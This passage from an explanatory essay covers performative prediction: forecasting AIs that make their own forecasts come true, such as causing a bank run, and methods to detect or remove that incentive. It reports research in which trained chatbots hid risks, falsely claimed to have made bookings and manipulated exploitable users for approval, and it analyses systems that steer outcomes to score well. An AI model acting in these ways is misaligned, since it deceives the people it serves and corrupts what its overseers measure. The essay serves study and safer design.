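The product is zero when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so any of these forecasts would be correct. If the AI announces 90%, its score is 1 − 2(0.1)² = 0.98 when there is a run and 1 − 2(0.9)² = −0.62 when there isn't. Its expected score is 0.9 × 0.98 − 0.1 × 0.62 = 0.82. By the same calculation, an honest forecast of 10% also has an expected score of 0.82.

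Now suppose the AI announces that a run is certain. The actual probability becomes 1 − 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.946. The AI scores 1 with probability 0.946 and −1 with probability 0.054, so its expected score is 0.892, the highest of any forecast.

| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
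| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

An AI that maximised this score would misreport, announcing 100% when the true figure is 94.6%. It would also choose which forecast to make true, and would pick the one that ruins the bank.

The AI could have either fault without the other. If it had to be honest, it would never announce 60%, because forecasts near 50% tend to score poorly, and it would be indifferent between a bank that probably survives and one that probably fails. If the lowest fixed point were 12% instead of 10%, an honest forecast of it would earn only 0.79, so the AI would score higher by forecasting the run. If instead the AI were confined to low forecasts, it would announce 3% when the true chance was 8.2%, but this misreport would leave the bank slightly safer than the honest 10% does. For the depositors, the choice between fixed points matters far more than the misreporting.

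An AI rewarded by the logarithmic score would still cause the run. Because this score imposes an unlimited penalty for announcing 100% and being wrong, the AI would announce about 97% instead, and the actual chance of a run would be about 94%.

### Repairing the scoring rule

Oesterheld and colleagues show that when there are only two outcomes, a designer can make misreporting as small as she likes. The error is at most L times the ratio of G′ to G″, so she needs a curve whose slope is small compared with the rate at which the slope changes. An exponential curve, G(p) = e^(Kp), works because G″ is K times G′ everywhere, which limits the error to at most L/K. If L is 0.5, setting K to 50 keeps the forecast within one percentage point of the true probability.

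The drawback is that the penalty for a small misreport is proportional to G″, which grows exponentially with p. With K = 50, the penalty for the same small misreport is about 72 billion times as large when the chance is 75% as when it is 25%. Accepting errors of up to five points allows K = 10, which reduces the ratio to about 150. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has uneven penalties, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. They point out that nobody could sensibly pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near one probability and a few cents near another. An AI trained with such a rule might predict badly wherever the penalties were small.

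The repair also leaves the AI able to choose between fixed points. This exponential curve rises all the way from 0 to 1, so a nearly honest AI would score highest by announcing the highest fixed point, a 90% chance of a run. If the designer applied the rule to the chance that the bank survives, the AI would instead score highest by announcing the fixed point where survival is most likely. The designer can use this to favour the better outcome, but only if she knows in advance which outcome is better, and she would have to decide this for every question.

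With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response function with a given L. When influence is weak, the smallest error a designer can guarantee shrinks only in proportion to L. The shape of the score helps explain why. For three outcomes, the possible forecasts form a triangle, and G is a bowl-shaped surface above it. To keep errors small, the surface has to curve sharply, relative to its slope, in every direction, including along its contour lines. Each contour would then have to be a tiny loop, but a bowl's contours get larger away from its lowest point, so they can't all be tiny. The exponential avoids this problem with two outcomes because the forecast can only move up or down.

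### What different kinds of training reward

These results concern the forecast with the highest expected score, but some common training methods would never lead to it. Treutlein and Hudson (2023) compare several training methods in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*.

Suppose developers train the bank forecaster by having it announce p, seeing whether a run follows, and adjusting p to improve its score on that outcome. As in the greedy retraining described earlier, each adjustment moves the forecast towards what happened, and on average the adjustments cancel out at a fixed point. This procedure treats the outcome as given, ignoring that the forecast helped to cause it. Programmers call the instruction to ignore such an effect a stop-gradient.

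A forecaster trained this way wouldn't keep announcing 100%, because there would be no run 5.4% of the time, and training would then lower its forecast. It would settle at 10% if it started below 60%, and at 90% if it started above. At a forecast of 50%, the actual chance of a run is 47.6%, so the forecast drifts down. At 70%, the chance is 71.8%, so it drifts up. Whether a run is likely then depends on where training happened to start, but the score doesn't favour either answer. Treutlein and Hudson consider this safer than an AI that selects a fixed point for its score, although the forecaster may still end up at a bad one.

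Other methods reward the consequences of the forecast. In a policy-gradient method, a standard form of reinforcement learning, the AI tries slightly different forecasts, and training makes those that earned more reward more likely. On average, this follows the whole slope of V, including the steering term. An AI that started at an honest 90% would move to 100%, and one that started at 10% would move to about 3%. The second AI would probably stay there if it tried only nearby forecasts, because the scores between 3% and 100% are much lower. Q-learning estimates the reward from each possible forecast and picks the forecast with the highest estimate, so with enough exploration it would find that forecasting a 100% chance of a run earns the most reward.

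Selection between models can have the same effect. If developers train several forecasters, deploy each of them and keep the one with the best record, they favour whichever made its own outcomes easiest to predict. Treutlein and Hudson give the example of an automated search over training settings that scores each setting by its total loss over a whole episode. That loss reflects the forecaster's influence on outcomes, even if the underlying training doesn't take it into account.

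Whether forecasts can affect the outcomes matters as much as the training method. Developers can use reinforcement learning to train a language model on forecasting questions whose answers are already known. A policy gradient would reward any influence the model had, but today's forecast can't change last year's election result. R is therefore flat, the steering term is zero, and an honest forecast gets the most reward. If the developers published the model's forecasts on live questions and rewarded it once the outcomes were known, the same method would start to reward influence.

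### What a model learns from questions it couldn't affect

Training on past questions neither rewards nor penalizes steering. Treutlein and Hudson discuss this in another post, signed Rubi and Johannes. They call an oracle "consequence-blind" if it ignores the effects of its own forecast when choosing an answer, and "consequence-aware" if it considers them. Both kinds would give the same answers to every historical question, so no one could tell them apart from the training data. Their answers would differ only after deployment, when people began to respond to the forecasts.

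For example, an AI trained on thousands of past bank failures might learn to report its best estimate, or it might learn to choose whatever report will score best. Both produce the same answers on past data, but on the newspaper's question the first gives an honest forecast and the second gives a forecast of certain ruin. Rubi and Johannes think full consequence-blindness is unlikely to arise by default, and say that nobody currently knows how to make it more likely. This is their judgement about how trained systems might generalise, and they have no experiments to support it.

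They are more hopeful about myopia, in which an AI considers only how each forecast will score and not how it will affect later ones. They think many training procedures could plausibly produce myopia by default. A myopic AI wouldn't make a bad forecast today to get easier questions next year. But it could still announce the bank run, because that forecast affects the same outcome it is scored on.

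An AI could also make self-fulfilling forecasts without having a model of itself. This idea came up in discussions that followed Abram Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a story about a prediction machine. Suppose the machine's model of the world includes a device whose forecasts usually come true, but doesn't identify that device as the machine itself. When the machine predicts what will happen after an important person consults the device, it will rate outcomes that match the device's forecast as more plausible. It therefore tends to settle on a fixed point, meaning a forecast that comes true once it has been given.

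Another contributor imagined somebody who often does what the machine predicts she will do. Her behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the regularities, and its predictions become even more accurate, though nobody set out to make her predictable. These are thought experiments, and whether a real system behaves like this depends on how it makes its predictions.

### Steering without a plan

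In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether changing the training method alone could make a system start to steer. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean any change in a system's data that its own behaviour causes. An incentive is "hidden" if influencing the data would improve performance but the system learns to behave as though it wouldn't.

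In their simplest test, a system repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each of which averages zero. Predicting zero for both would normally be best, but if the system predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an average total squared error of 2 per round. A system that always predicted zero for the first number and just over 0.5 for the second would add about 0.25 to its error on the second but eliminate its error on the first, for a total of about 1.25.

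Ordinary gradient descent almost never led to this. It adjusts each prediction towards the numbers it has just seen, which keeps the predictions close to zero. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a system side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the systems often learned to make the bad prediction. A copy whose second prediction happened to rise above 0.5 got easier data and a better score, so the procedure duplicated it without any copy having to understand why it was doing well.

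The second test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma that a system plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns it half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers its reward in the next round by a full point. Krueger and colleagues set the system to maximize only its immediate reward, so it should have defected. It did under ordinary training, but with population-based training it often cooperated, especially with large populations and short intervals between replacements.

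Q-learning sometimes failed this test even without selection between copies. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time, although it too was supposed to consider only the immediate reward. This seems to have happened because the system usually repeated its last move, so most of its data came from cooperating after cooperation, which earns 0, or defecting after defection, which earns −0.5. Cooperation therefore looked about as good as defection, even though defecting always earns more reward after any given previous move. Training data can thus lead a system to favor actions that benefit it later, even when it is set up to consider only the immediate reward.

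Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender, in which a small neural network tried to predict which type of article each user would click on. Displaying an article at the top of the page made the user more interested in that type, and users who didn't like what they saw visited less often. The researchers selected among 20 copies of the recommender on accuracy alone. Compared with ordinary training, this made the recommender accurate sooner and made users' interests change faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, and after a few hundred steps usually only one type of user remained.

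Among equally accurate recommenders, those trained with selection changed users more than the others did only when accuracy was above 60%, and changed them less when accuracy was low. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong systems can exploit the incentive.

These experiments are direct evidence that rewarding accuracy can produce steering, even in a system that doesn't plan. But the researchers wrote the rules for how the data responded, and made the test cases simple enough that any incentive would be easy to find. In the recommender experiment, users' interests would have changed under any training method, so the experiment shows only that selection can increase the change, not how often selection between real models does so.

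### Language models that steer for approval

Language models can learn to influence the people who rate them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot to maximise the approval of simulated users. They started with Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. Another language model played the user and rated each conversation from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as a thumbs-up and the worst sixteenth as a thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated the process.

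One setting closely resembles a performative prediction, because the chatbot's advice changed what users did, which in turn changed its reward. Users asked for advice about something risky they hadn't tried, such as gambling, and then decided whether to do it. In the simulation, those who went ahead had a good experience, which made them rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and users became much more likely to go ahead.

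In another setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool always failed. Users reacted badly when the chatbot admitted this, so it learned to claim that it had made the booking. When the researchers used a language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking but learned to talk users out of the trip, which gave them less reason to mind that the booking had failed.

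The chatbots also learned whom to manipulate. In simulated therapy conversations, some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging habits such as heavy drinking, while others rewarded it for sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable in this way, the chatbot learned to encourage them and to behave properly with everyone else. In a variant where the opening messages gave no clue to the kind of user, the chatbot had to infer it during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of conversations with the others. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no difference from the original model, especially when few users were exploitable.

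Training on approval produced similar problems in Google's Gemma 2 models, so the result isn't limited to one model. However, the researchers chose settings where harmful behaviour would earn approval, and they didn't test the chatbots on real users. They accept that some of the settings are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that never works. They argue that the findings still matter if a small minority of users give this kind of feedback, which seems plausible.

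None of these chatbots was rewarded for correct forecasts, so the experiments show steering for approval, not for accuracy. An AI could also try to look right by influencing the person who marks its answers. Williams and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues, also from 2024, in which training on human judgements led language models to mislead people into approving wrong answers to factual and programming questions. That training is closer to rewarding accuracy, but the models changed the judges' opinions, not the facts. The nearest evidence of a system changing the facts to improve its accuracy is Krueger and colleagues' toy recommender, which wasn't a language model and had no real users.

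### How strong is the incentive?

A sceptic can accept all the theorems and still doubt that accuracy training will lead to much steering. Training questions about the past leave nothing to steer, and most single forecasts about the future have very little effect. Suppose 80% is a correct forecast and each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the chance of the event by a hundredth of a percentage point. The best-scoring forecast is then 80.3%. It improves the expected score by about 0.00002, and the developers would need roughly five billion forecasts under each policy for that difference to be twice its standard error. Given the random variation in outcomes, such a small reward would be very unlikely to affect training.

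A predictor also needn't do anything like planning. A neural network that has learned to turn news reports into probabilities may not represent its readers at all, let alone calculate how they would respond. Krueger and colleagues' results weaken this argument when developers select models by their live performance, because selection can favour influence that no model has planned. But a model that developers train and choose entirely on past questions would steer only if it had learned to pursue a high score for its own sake and then applied that aim to questions where it had influence. That is possible, but neither Krueger's experiments nor Williams's tested it.

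The incentive can be much stronger when many people see the same forecast, as in the bank run, or when someone asks the AI what to do. Suppose a company always follows an AI's recommendation, and the developers reward the AI for accurately forecasting how the recommended project will turn out. One project has an 80% chance of making a large profit, and another has a 95% chance of making a tiny one. Under the quadratic score, an honest forecast earns an expected 0.68 for the first project and 0.905 for the second. The AI gets more reward by recommending the second project because it is easier to predict, although the company would probably prefer the first.

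## How can the effect of advice be told apart from its accuracy?

An AI that steers companies towards easily predicted projects will have an excellent forecasting record. To find out whether it has also helped them, an analyst might start with a log of each company's situation, the advice it got and what happened next, and try to work out the advice's accuracy, effect and advantage. Accuracy is how often the advice came true. Effect is how much giving the advice changed the outcome, compared with giving none. Advantage is how much better the outcome was than it would have been with the best alternative advice.

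These quantities can differ. In the earlier two-project example, A succeeds 70% of the time with the AI's recommendation and 50% without it, while B succeeds 80% of the time with it and 60% without. Suppose every company follows the advice but would have chosen B without it.

| Advice | Accuracy | Effect | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Choose A" | 70% | +10 points | −10 points |
| "Choose B" | 80% | +20 points | +10 points |

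A forecast of rain over an empty stretch of ocean can be accurate but have no effect. If a warning that a boiler will explode leads the owner to replace it, the warning has a large effect even though the predicted explosion never happens.

The log records accuracy directly. To find the effect or the advantage, the analyst has to compare what happened with something that didn't happen.

### The chance of success after each piece of advice

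In *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, Kim and Perdomo set out a model for this comparison. A case arrives with features x, the adviser announces a prediction or recommendation a, and a good outcome follows with probability p*(x, a). This does for each case what the response function R did for a single public forecast. An analyst who knew p* could calculate

effect of a = p*(x, a) − p*(x, no advice)

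advantage of a = p*(x, a) − the highest p*(x, b) for any other advice b.

Kim and Perdomo call this setting outcome performativity because advice can change outcomes but not features. Perdomo's randomised forecasting method has the same restriction. Kim and Perdomo also assume that people respond only to the advice itself, so the same advice has the same effect whichever system produced it.

### Why a consistent adviser defeats the analysis

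Suppose the AI always recommends A to retailers and B to manufacturers, and the log shows success rates of 70% and 80%. The recommendation may have raised each rate by 20 percentage points, or it may have added nothing, because retailers using A and manufacturers using B would have succeeded at those rates anyway. Both explanations fit the log. More entries wouldn't help, because the AI never gave either group any other advice.

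*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves that this problem is general. If an adviser is deterministic, always giving the same advice for the same features, the log can't determine p* without further assumptions, because for any explanation in which the advice matters, another in which only the features matter fits equally well.

Statisticians call the missing condition overlap, or positivity. To estimate what a new policy would do, the analyst needs data in which similar cases had some chance of receiving the treatment the policy would give them. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) points out that recording more about each case can make this condition harder to meet. If the log lists only a company's industry, the analyst may find two retailers that got different advice, but the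 AI may have advised one of them differently because it was short of cash. Adding cash reserves to the log lets the analyst account for that difference, but may leave no two matching companies that got different advice.

Leaving the advice out of the analysis causes another error. Suppose a lender learns to predict defaults from features alone while using one model to set interest rates, and then replaces that model. If each extra point of predicted risk raises the true risk by 0.2 points, and the new model's predictions differ from the old one's by 30 points, the forecasts learned under the old model will be off by six points. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that the extra squared error grows with the square of the performative effect and with the average squared difference between the two models' predictions.

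### Using the prediction as an input

They propose recording every prediction and then training a second model on the features and the prediction together, which they call "predicting from predictions". If it works, the second model estimates p*, and a lender can use it to estimate what would happen under a new model before deploying it. They identify three conditions under which this can work.

The simplest way to separate the two is to use randomness in the predictions. Some systems already add random noise to their outputs to protect people's privacy, so similar people get slightly different predictions. An analyst can then compare people with the same features and see how their outcomes vary with the prediction. She can draw conclusions only about predictions within the range that the noise covers.

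An analyst can also isolate the effect of a prediction if the prediction depends on the features in a more complicated way than the outcome directly does. Suppose an outcome equals 2x + 0.5a, where x is a feature and a is the prediction. If a = x, the outcomes equal 2.5x, and the analyst can't divide the 2.5 between the feature and the prediction. If a = x + x², the outcomes equal 2.5x + 0.5x². An analyst who knows that the direct effect of x is linear can attribute the x² term to the prediction. That term is half as large in the outcome as in the prediction, so the effect of the prediction is 0.5.

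That knowledge is hard to get. A predictor trained on real outcomes tends to learn any curves in the real relationship between inputs and outcomes, so an analyst who wrongly assumed a straight line would attribute those curves to the predictor's influence. The method works best when the predictor has complications that the real relationship lacks, which in practice often means that the predictor makes mistakes.

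Finally, when a system turns a continuous score into a few distinct outputs, analysts can compare people just above and just below a cut-off, as researchers did for Wisconsin's dropout warnings. To apply the estimate to people far from the cut-off, they have to assume that the label affects everybody equally. Rankings also turn scores into distinct positions. Hardt and colleagues cite an observational study of search advertising in which moving an advert from the second slot to the first gained it 0.0048 clicks per display, an increase of 21% over the second slot's average.

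Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the method on census data about income, to which they added invented performative effects. With a deterministic linear predictor, the second model attributed the whole outcome to the prediction's effect. If the true effect was 0.2, it would estimate 1.2, and it did worse on new predictors than a model that ignored predictions. When the researchers added noise to the predictions, used a more complicated predictor or rounded its outputs, the second model did about as well as one trained on data from the new predictor. Because the researchers chose how outcomes responded to predictions, the test confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not that real responses meet those assumptions. They advise changing a deployed model gradually instead of relying on estimates far from past predictions.

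The paper's most practical recommendation is to record predictions. All of these methods require them, and public data sets rarely include them.

### Tossing a coin for the recommendation

A more reliable approach is to choose the advice at random. Suppose the AI recommends A or B to each company by the toss of a coin, and some companies go against the advice for reasons unrelated to their chances of success. The analyst can then estimate each project's success rate with and without the AI's recommendation. If the recommendation raises the rate from 50% to 70% for A and from 60% to 80% for B, its effect is 20 points for either project. B is 10 points better than A, whether both are recommended or neither is.

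The rates of 50% and 60% come from companies that went against the advice. If those companies were unusually confident or badly run, the estimates would be wrong. A safer comparison includes every company, whether or not it followed the advice. If 90% follow it, those told to choose A succeed 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 60% = 69% of the time, and those told to choose B succeed 77% of the time. The coin flip alone determined which group each company was in, so the eight-point difference measures how much recommending B instead of A raises the success rate when 90% of companies follow the advice.

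An analyst who tosses a coin to decide whether the AI recommends A or B also needs a third group of companies that get no recommendation, to show what happens without advice. In the earlier version where companies moved staff away from the other project, A succeeded 70% of the time when the AI recommended it and 30% when the AI recommended B. Without any recommendation, A would succeed 50% of the time. Only 20 points of the 40-point gap are therefore an improvement from recommending A, and the other 20 are the harm to A from losing staff when the AI recommends B.

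### How many cases the comparison takes

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, use the same idea to test for performativity before anyone trains a model. Each case receives a prediction of 0 or 1 at random, and a standard statistical test compares the outcomes of the two groups. They warn against comparing cases that an expert rated 0 with cases he rated 1, because his ratings depend on the cases themselves. If the two groups' success rates add up to s and differ by d, they estimate that the test needs about

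N = 3.84 × (2s − s²)/(2d²)

cases in each group, using the usual 5% threshold for significance.

For project A's rates of 70% and 50%, that is about 46 companies per group. Detecting that recommending B (80%) beats recommending A (70%) takes about 144 per group, and if the rates were 70% and 71%, it would take about 16,000. These figures are optimistic. With N cases per group, the expected difference only just reaches the threshold, so the trial would miss a real effect about half the time. Raising the chance of detection to roughly 80% takes twice as many cases.

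Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for the pairs of rates that a test can't distinguish with a given number of cases. In their simulations, even 10,000 cases per group weren't enough to reliably distinguish nearly equal rates. A test that finds no difference therefore shows only that any average effect is probably too small to detect in a trial of that size.

Large effects in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. Suppose half the companies are bold and half are cautious, and the AI randomly tells each one to expand or to wait. Bold companies told to expand and cautious ones told to wait succeed 70% of the time, while the others succeed 30% of the time. Both pieces of advice then have an average success rate of 50%, so a test that compares averages would find no effect, even though the right advice raises every company's success rate by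 40 percentage points. Gower-Winter and Krempl avoid this problem by assuming that predictions have the same effect on all cases.

### One trial for many goals

The example of the bold and cautious companies is adapted from one that Kim and Perdomo use to show that random advice is not enough by itself. Logistic regression with separate weights for the type of company and the advice would predict 50% for everyone, because neither is related to success on its own. Adding a term for the combination of the two fixes the problem here, but with dozens of features, the analyst won't know in advance which combinations matter.

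Kim and Perdomo prove that she doesn't need to learn p* completely. She first lists the advice rules she would consider, such as "tell bold companies to expand", and the goals she might have. For each rule and goal, she checks whether her model correctly predicts the average result. She can do this without deploying the rule, by looking at the cases in which the random advice happened to match it. Where the model is wrong, she corrects it and checks again. She also has to check the rules that the model recommends, since those are the ones she will use.

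Once the model passes every check, she can use it to choose advice for any goal on the list, and that advice will do nearly as well as the best rule she considered. Kim and Perdomo call such a model a performative omnipredictor. The goals can conflict. For example, a company could use the same trial to find both the advice that makes success most likely and the advice whose results are easiest to forecast. By comparing the two, it could learn how much success it would give up by rewarding an AI only for accuracy.

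Unlike earlier methods for finding an optimal model, the proof does not assume that advice has a small or simple effect. The number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules and goals, so the lists of both can be long. It grows faster with the number of different pieces of advice the adviser can give. This is manageable for an AI that recommends A or B. But an assistant that writes a new paragraph for each user almost never gives exactly the same advice twice, so the analyst would first have to sort its answers into a few kinds.

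### Forecasts that nobody sees

An analyst can also have the AI make a forecast and keep it sealed until the outcome is known. Like Grunberg and Modigliani's private prediction, a sealed forecast can't influence the outcome, so if it comes true, the forecast wasn't the cause. If the AI picks A in a sealed forecast, staff don't work harder on A, and it succeeds 50% of the time against B's 60%, which reveals a mistake that didn't show in the public record.

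*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses the best example, a randomised trial in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge there decides whether to release people after arrest on a signed promise or demand cash bail. A risk-assessment formula produced a recommendation in every case, but the judge saw it only in a randomly chosen subset.

The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of the cases where the judge saw it and in 69.9% of the cases where it was hidden. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. Someone who had only the cases where the judge saw the recommendation might conclude that the formula had great influence.

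The researchers also asked whether the advice improved the decisions. A judge can make two kinds of mistake: releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime or miss a court date, and demanding bail from someone who would have done neither. Only the first can be observed, because nobody sees how a person would have behaved under a different decision. The number of unnecessary bail decisions equals the number of people who would have behaved well if released, minus the number of those people the judge released. The first number is unknown, but randomisation makes it about the same proportion of cases in both groups, so it cancels out when the analyst subtracts one group's error rate from the other's. She can therefore measure the change in errors without knowing the total.

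Seeing the recommendation made no significant difference to the judge's error rate. Following the formula automatically would have been worse, mainly because it recommended bail too often. The trial covers only one formula in one county, but it shows that advice can agree with most decisions and still do almost nothing to improve them.

The method relies on the arrested person not knowing whether the judge saw the recommendation, so that the advice can affect behaviour only through the decision. The companies in the two-project example don't meet this condition, because their staff know which project the AI chose and work harder on it.

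A sealed forecast also shows accuracy only in a world without the advice, where the best choice may differ from the best one once people respond. In the earlier variant where a recommendation would raise A to 85% and B to 80%, sealed forecasts would favour B, although A is the better recommendation. The AI also has to know whether its forecast will be published. In the election example, 40% was the right forecast to publish and 35% the right one to keep secret, so an AI that seals a forecast of 40% may look wrong only because nobody told it that the forecast would stay hidden. Asking the AI for both forecasts solves this problem, and the difference between them is its estimate of how much publication would change the outcome.

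Sealing a forecast removes only the AI's influence. If doctors reach the same prognosis on their own and withdraw treatment, the withdrawal will make a sealed prediction of death come true, just as it would a published one.

### Trials of AI assistants

Researchers have begun to run randomised trials of AI assistants over weeks or months. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial at several institutions, loneliness fell over a semester among people who used an AI well-being tool, but it also fell in the control group, probably because students were making friends. The tool's effect was only the extra decline among users, so a before-and-after comparison would have overstated it by counting the whole decline. The measured benefits for mood were statistically significant but very small.

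The assistant can also change during a long trial. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) describes a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot in which the researchers had to retrain the model that gave dietary counselling, so participants used more than one version of the chatbot. It also temporarily lost access to their food diaries.

These trials measure the effect of having an assistant, or a particular version of it. They don't show whether a given recommendation was better than the alternatives. Testing that would require randomising the recommendations themselves.

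### What randomisation costs

Randomising advice means sometimes giving worse advice. If an analyst tells 290 companies to choose A, about 29 more of them will fail than if she had recommended B. That may be acceptable when thousands of companies will face the same choice later, but not for a decision about life support. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that randomising a credit score would mean assigning interest rates at random, which regulation prohibits lenders from doing.

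Smaller variations in the predictions do less harm but require more cases to measure the effect. If a lender changes its predictions by five percentage points, and each point moves the outcome rate by 0.2 points, the outcome rate moves by one point. With rates around 70%, detecting that change takes 16,000 cases per group.

Some advice affects people who didn't receive it. In the earlier example of two equally good file formats, 85% of people use the one the AI recommends. If the analyst randomly tells a few people to use the other, those people can share files with only about 15% of users, so the recommended format will look much better in the trial. To learn that the two are equally good, she would have to change the recommendation for whole communities at once. Each community then counts as little more than one case, however many people live there. She can't randomise a forecast about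 a single national bank, because there is only one case.

Outcomes can also take years to arrive, as graduation does. Quicker measures, such as attendance, help only if they move in step with it.

People in a trial usually know whether they have received advice. Those who get none may guess that they are in the control group, become discouraged, or ask another AI. Giving every group some advice reduces this problem, but then the trial no longer shows what happens without advice.

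The effect of advice also depends on how much people trust the adviser, which can change during a trial. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants asked chatbots for advice for a week and afterwards felt more comfortable consulting a chatbot than a friend or an expert. Those who used a standard chatbot, or one that remembered earlier conversations, also became less comfortable asking people. Because every group used a chatbot, the study can't prove that chatbots caused this decline. If trust grows this quickly, a measurement from the first week may understate the effect in the tenth.

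Randomising can also reduce trust. The viewers who rated a comedy largely ignored the predicted score when researchers called the system tentative. Similarly, a company may not work harder on a project if it learns that a coin chose it. The trial would then show little or no boost, even if the AI's ordinary recommendations add 20 points. Keeping the coin secret would preserve the boost, but the companies would be taking part in an experiment without knowing it.

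## Which scoring and training schemes remove the reward for influence?

A trial can show that an AI's forecasts cause bank runs, but it doesn't change the scoring rule that rewards the AI for causing them. A designer can remove that reward by scoring each forecast on an outcome it does not affect. Or she can let the forecast affect the outcome but change the score, the form of the answer or the training so that the AI gains nothing by causing one outcome rather than another.

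### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

A sealed forecast can't influence anybody, and Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, turned this fact into a way of rewarding an AI. They call their design a counterfactual oracle. Each time someone asks it a question, there is a small chance that its answer is erased before anyone reads it. An automated system then waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule. In all other cases, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read its answer. If the oracle answers p, then

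expected reward = chance of erasure × expected score of p when nobody reads it.

The chance of erasure doesn't depend on p, and an erased answer can't change the outcome. The oracle can therefore raise its reward only by matching p to what happens when nobody reads the answer.

Suppose the bank in the earlier example has a 5% chance of a run if nobody publishes a forecast. The oracle does best by answering 5%, which has an expected quadratic score of 0.905 in the erased cases. Answering 100% was the best strategy when the oracle's score depended on published forecasts, but it would now have an expected score of −0.90, because depositors never see an erased answer and so it can't cause a run. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, a 2019 paper, makes the same point with a diagram of two copies of the world, one with readers and one without, in which only the copy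 without readers has an arrow leading to the reward.

The drawback is that the answer may be wrong once people read it. If the newspaper publishes the 5%, the actual chance of a run is 8.5% under the earlier response function. Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same kind of gap in a simulation, in which a small neural network learned to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a prediction was public, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6, and was predicted to make 6, therefore made 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on erased predictions but not on public ones. A public prediction of 10.5 would have been right for that company, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, but training did not reward the network for finding it.

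In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) objects that people who ask a question intend to read the answer, so a forecast that assumes they won't describes the wrong situation. This matters more the more the answer affects the outcome, as it can in a bank run.

The design also has practical drawbacks. The oracle learns only from erased answers, so if the operators erase 1% of them, they need 100,000 questions to produce 1,000 training examples, and in those 1,000 cases nobody gets an answer. An automated system must check the result without being open to manipulation itself. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, doctors have to test the treatment even when they haven't seen the oracle's answer. They also can't put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. If they did, the first oracle might forecast a world in which they had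 read the second oracle's answer, and its reward would again depend on how people respond to a forecast.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest restricting an oracle to a short list of answers that are probably safe. This limits the damage an answer can do, but people read every answer, so the reward for influence remains. They warn that the worst questions for such an oracle are those where an unlikely answer becomes likely because the oracle gives it.

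### Forecasting each action separately

Another approach is to forecast the outcome under each possible response to the forecast. Suppose a government imposes social distancing whenever a forecast gives more than a 50% chance of many Covid-19 cases, and distancing always prevents them. A forecast of many cases leads to few, and a forecast of few leads to many, so no single forecast is right. But "many cases without distancing, few with it" is right whatever the government does. Boeken and colleagues call such a target "forecast-invariant", meaning that once the action is known, the forecast makes no further difference to the outcome.

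Making a forecast conditional on the action doesn't always stop it from influencing the outcome. In the two-project example, staff worked harder on the project the AI recommended, so even a forecast of how project A would do if the company chose it could change A's chance of success. The forecast would also have to be conditional on staff effort. Suppose we know only which variables affect which. Boeken and colleagues prove that we can then be sure a correct conditional forecast exists only if its conditions cover every route by which the forecast could affect the outcome.

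Conditional forecasts also create a new way to steer outcomes, because they influence which action people take. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) recounts an example from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm. In a version with products, a company launches whichever of two products its expert considers more likely to succeed. The new product has a 50% chance of success and the old one 25%. The expert's score is the negative of her squared error.

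If she reports both chances honestly, the company launches the new product and her expected score is −0.25. If she says that the new product has only a 20% chance, the company launches the old one and her expected score rises to about −0.19, because the old product is easier to predict and nobody tests her forecast for the new one. Her record would be perfectly calibrated, but she would have halved the company's chance of success.

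Othman and Sandholm proved that if a company always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can remove the forecaster's reward for influencing the choice. The same problem affects decision markets, in which traders bet on what would happen under each action and the organisers use the prices to choose an action.

In 2011, Chen and colleagues showed how to restore honesty by giving every action some chance of being chosen. The company divides the expert's score by the probability with which it chose the action it took. Write π(a) for the probability of action a and S(a) for the expected score of the forecast about it. Adding up over all the actions, the expert's expected reward is

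sum of π(a) × S(a)/π(a) = sum of S(a).

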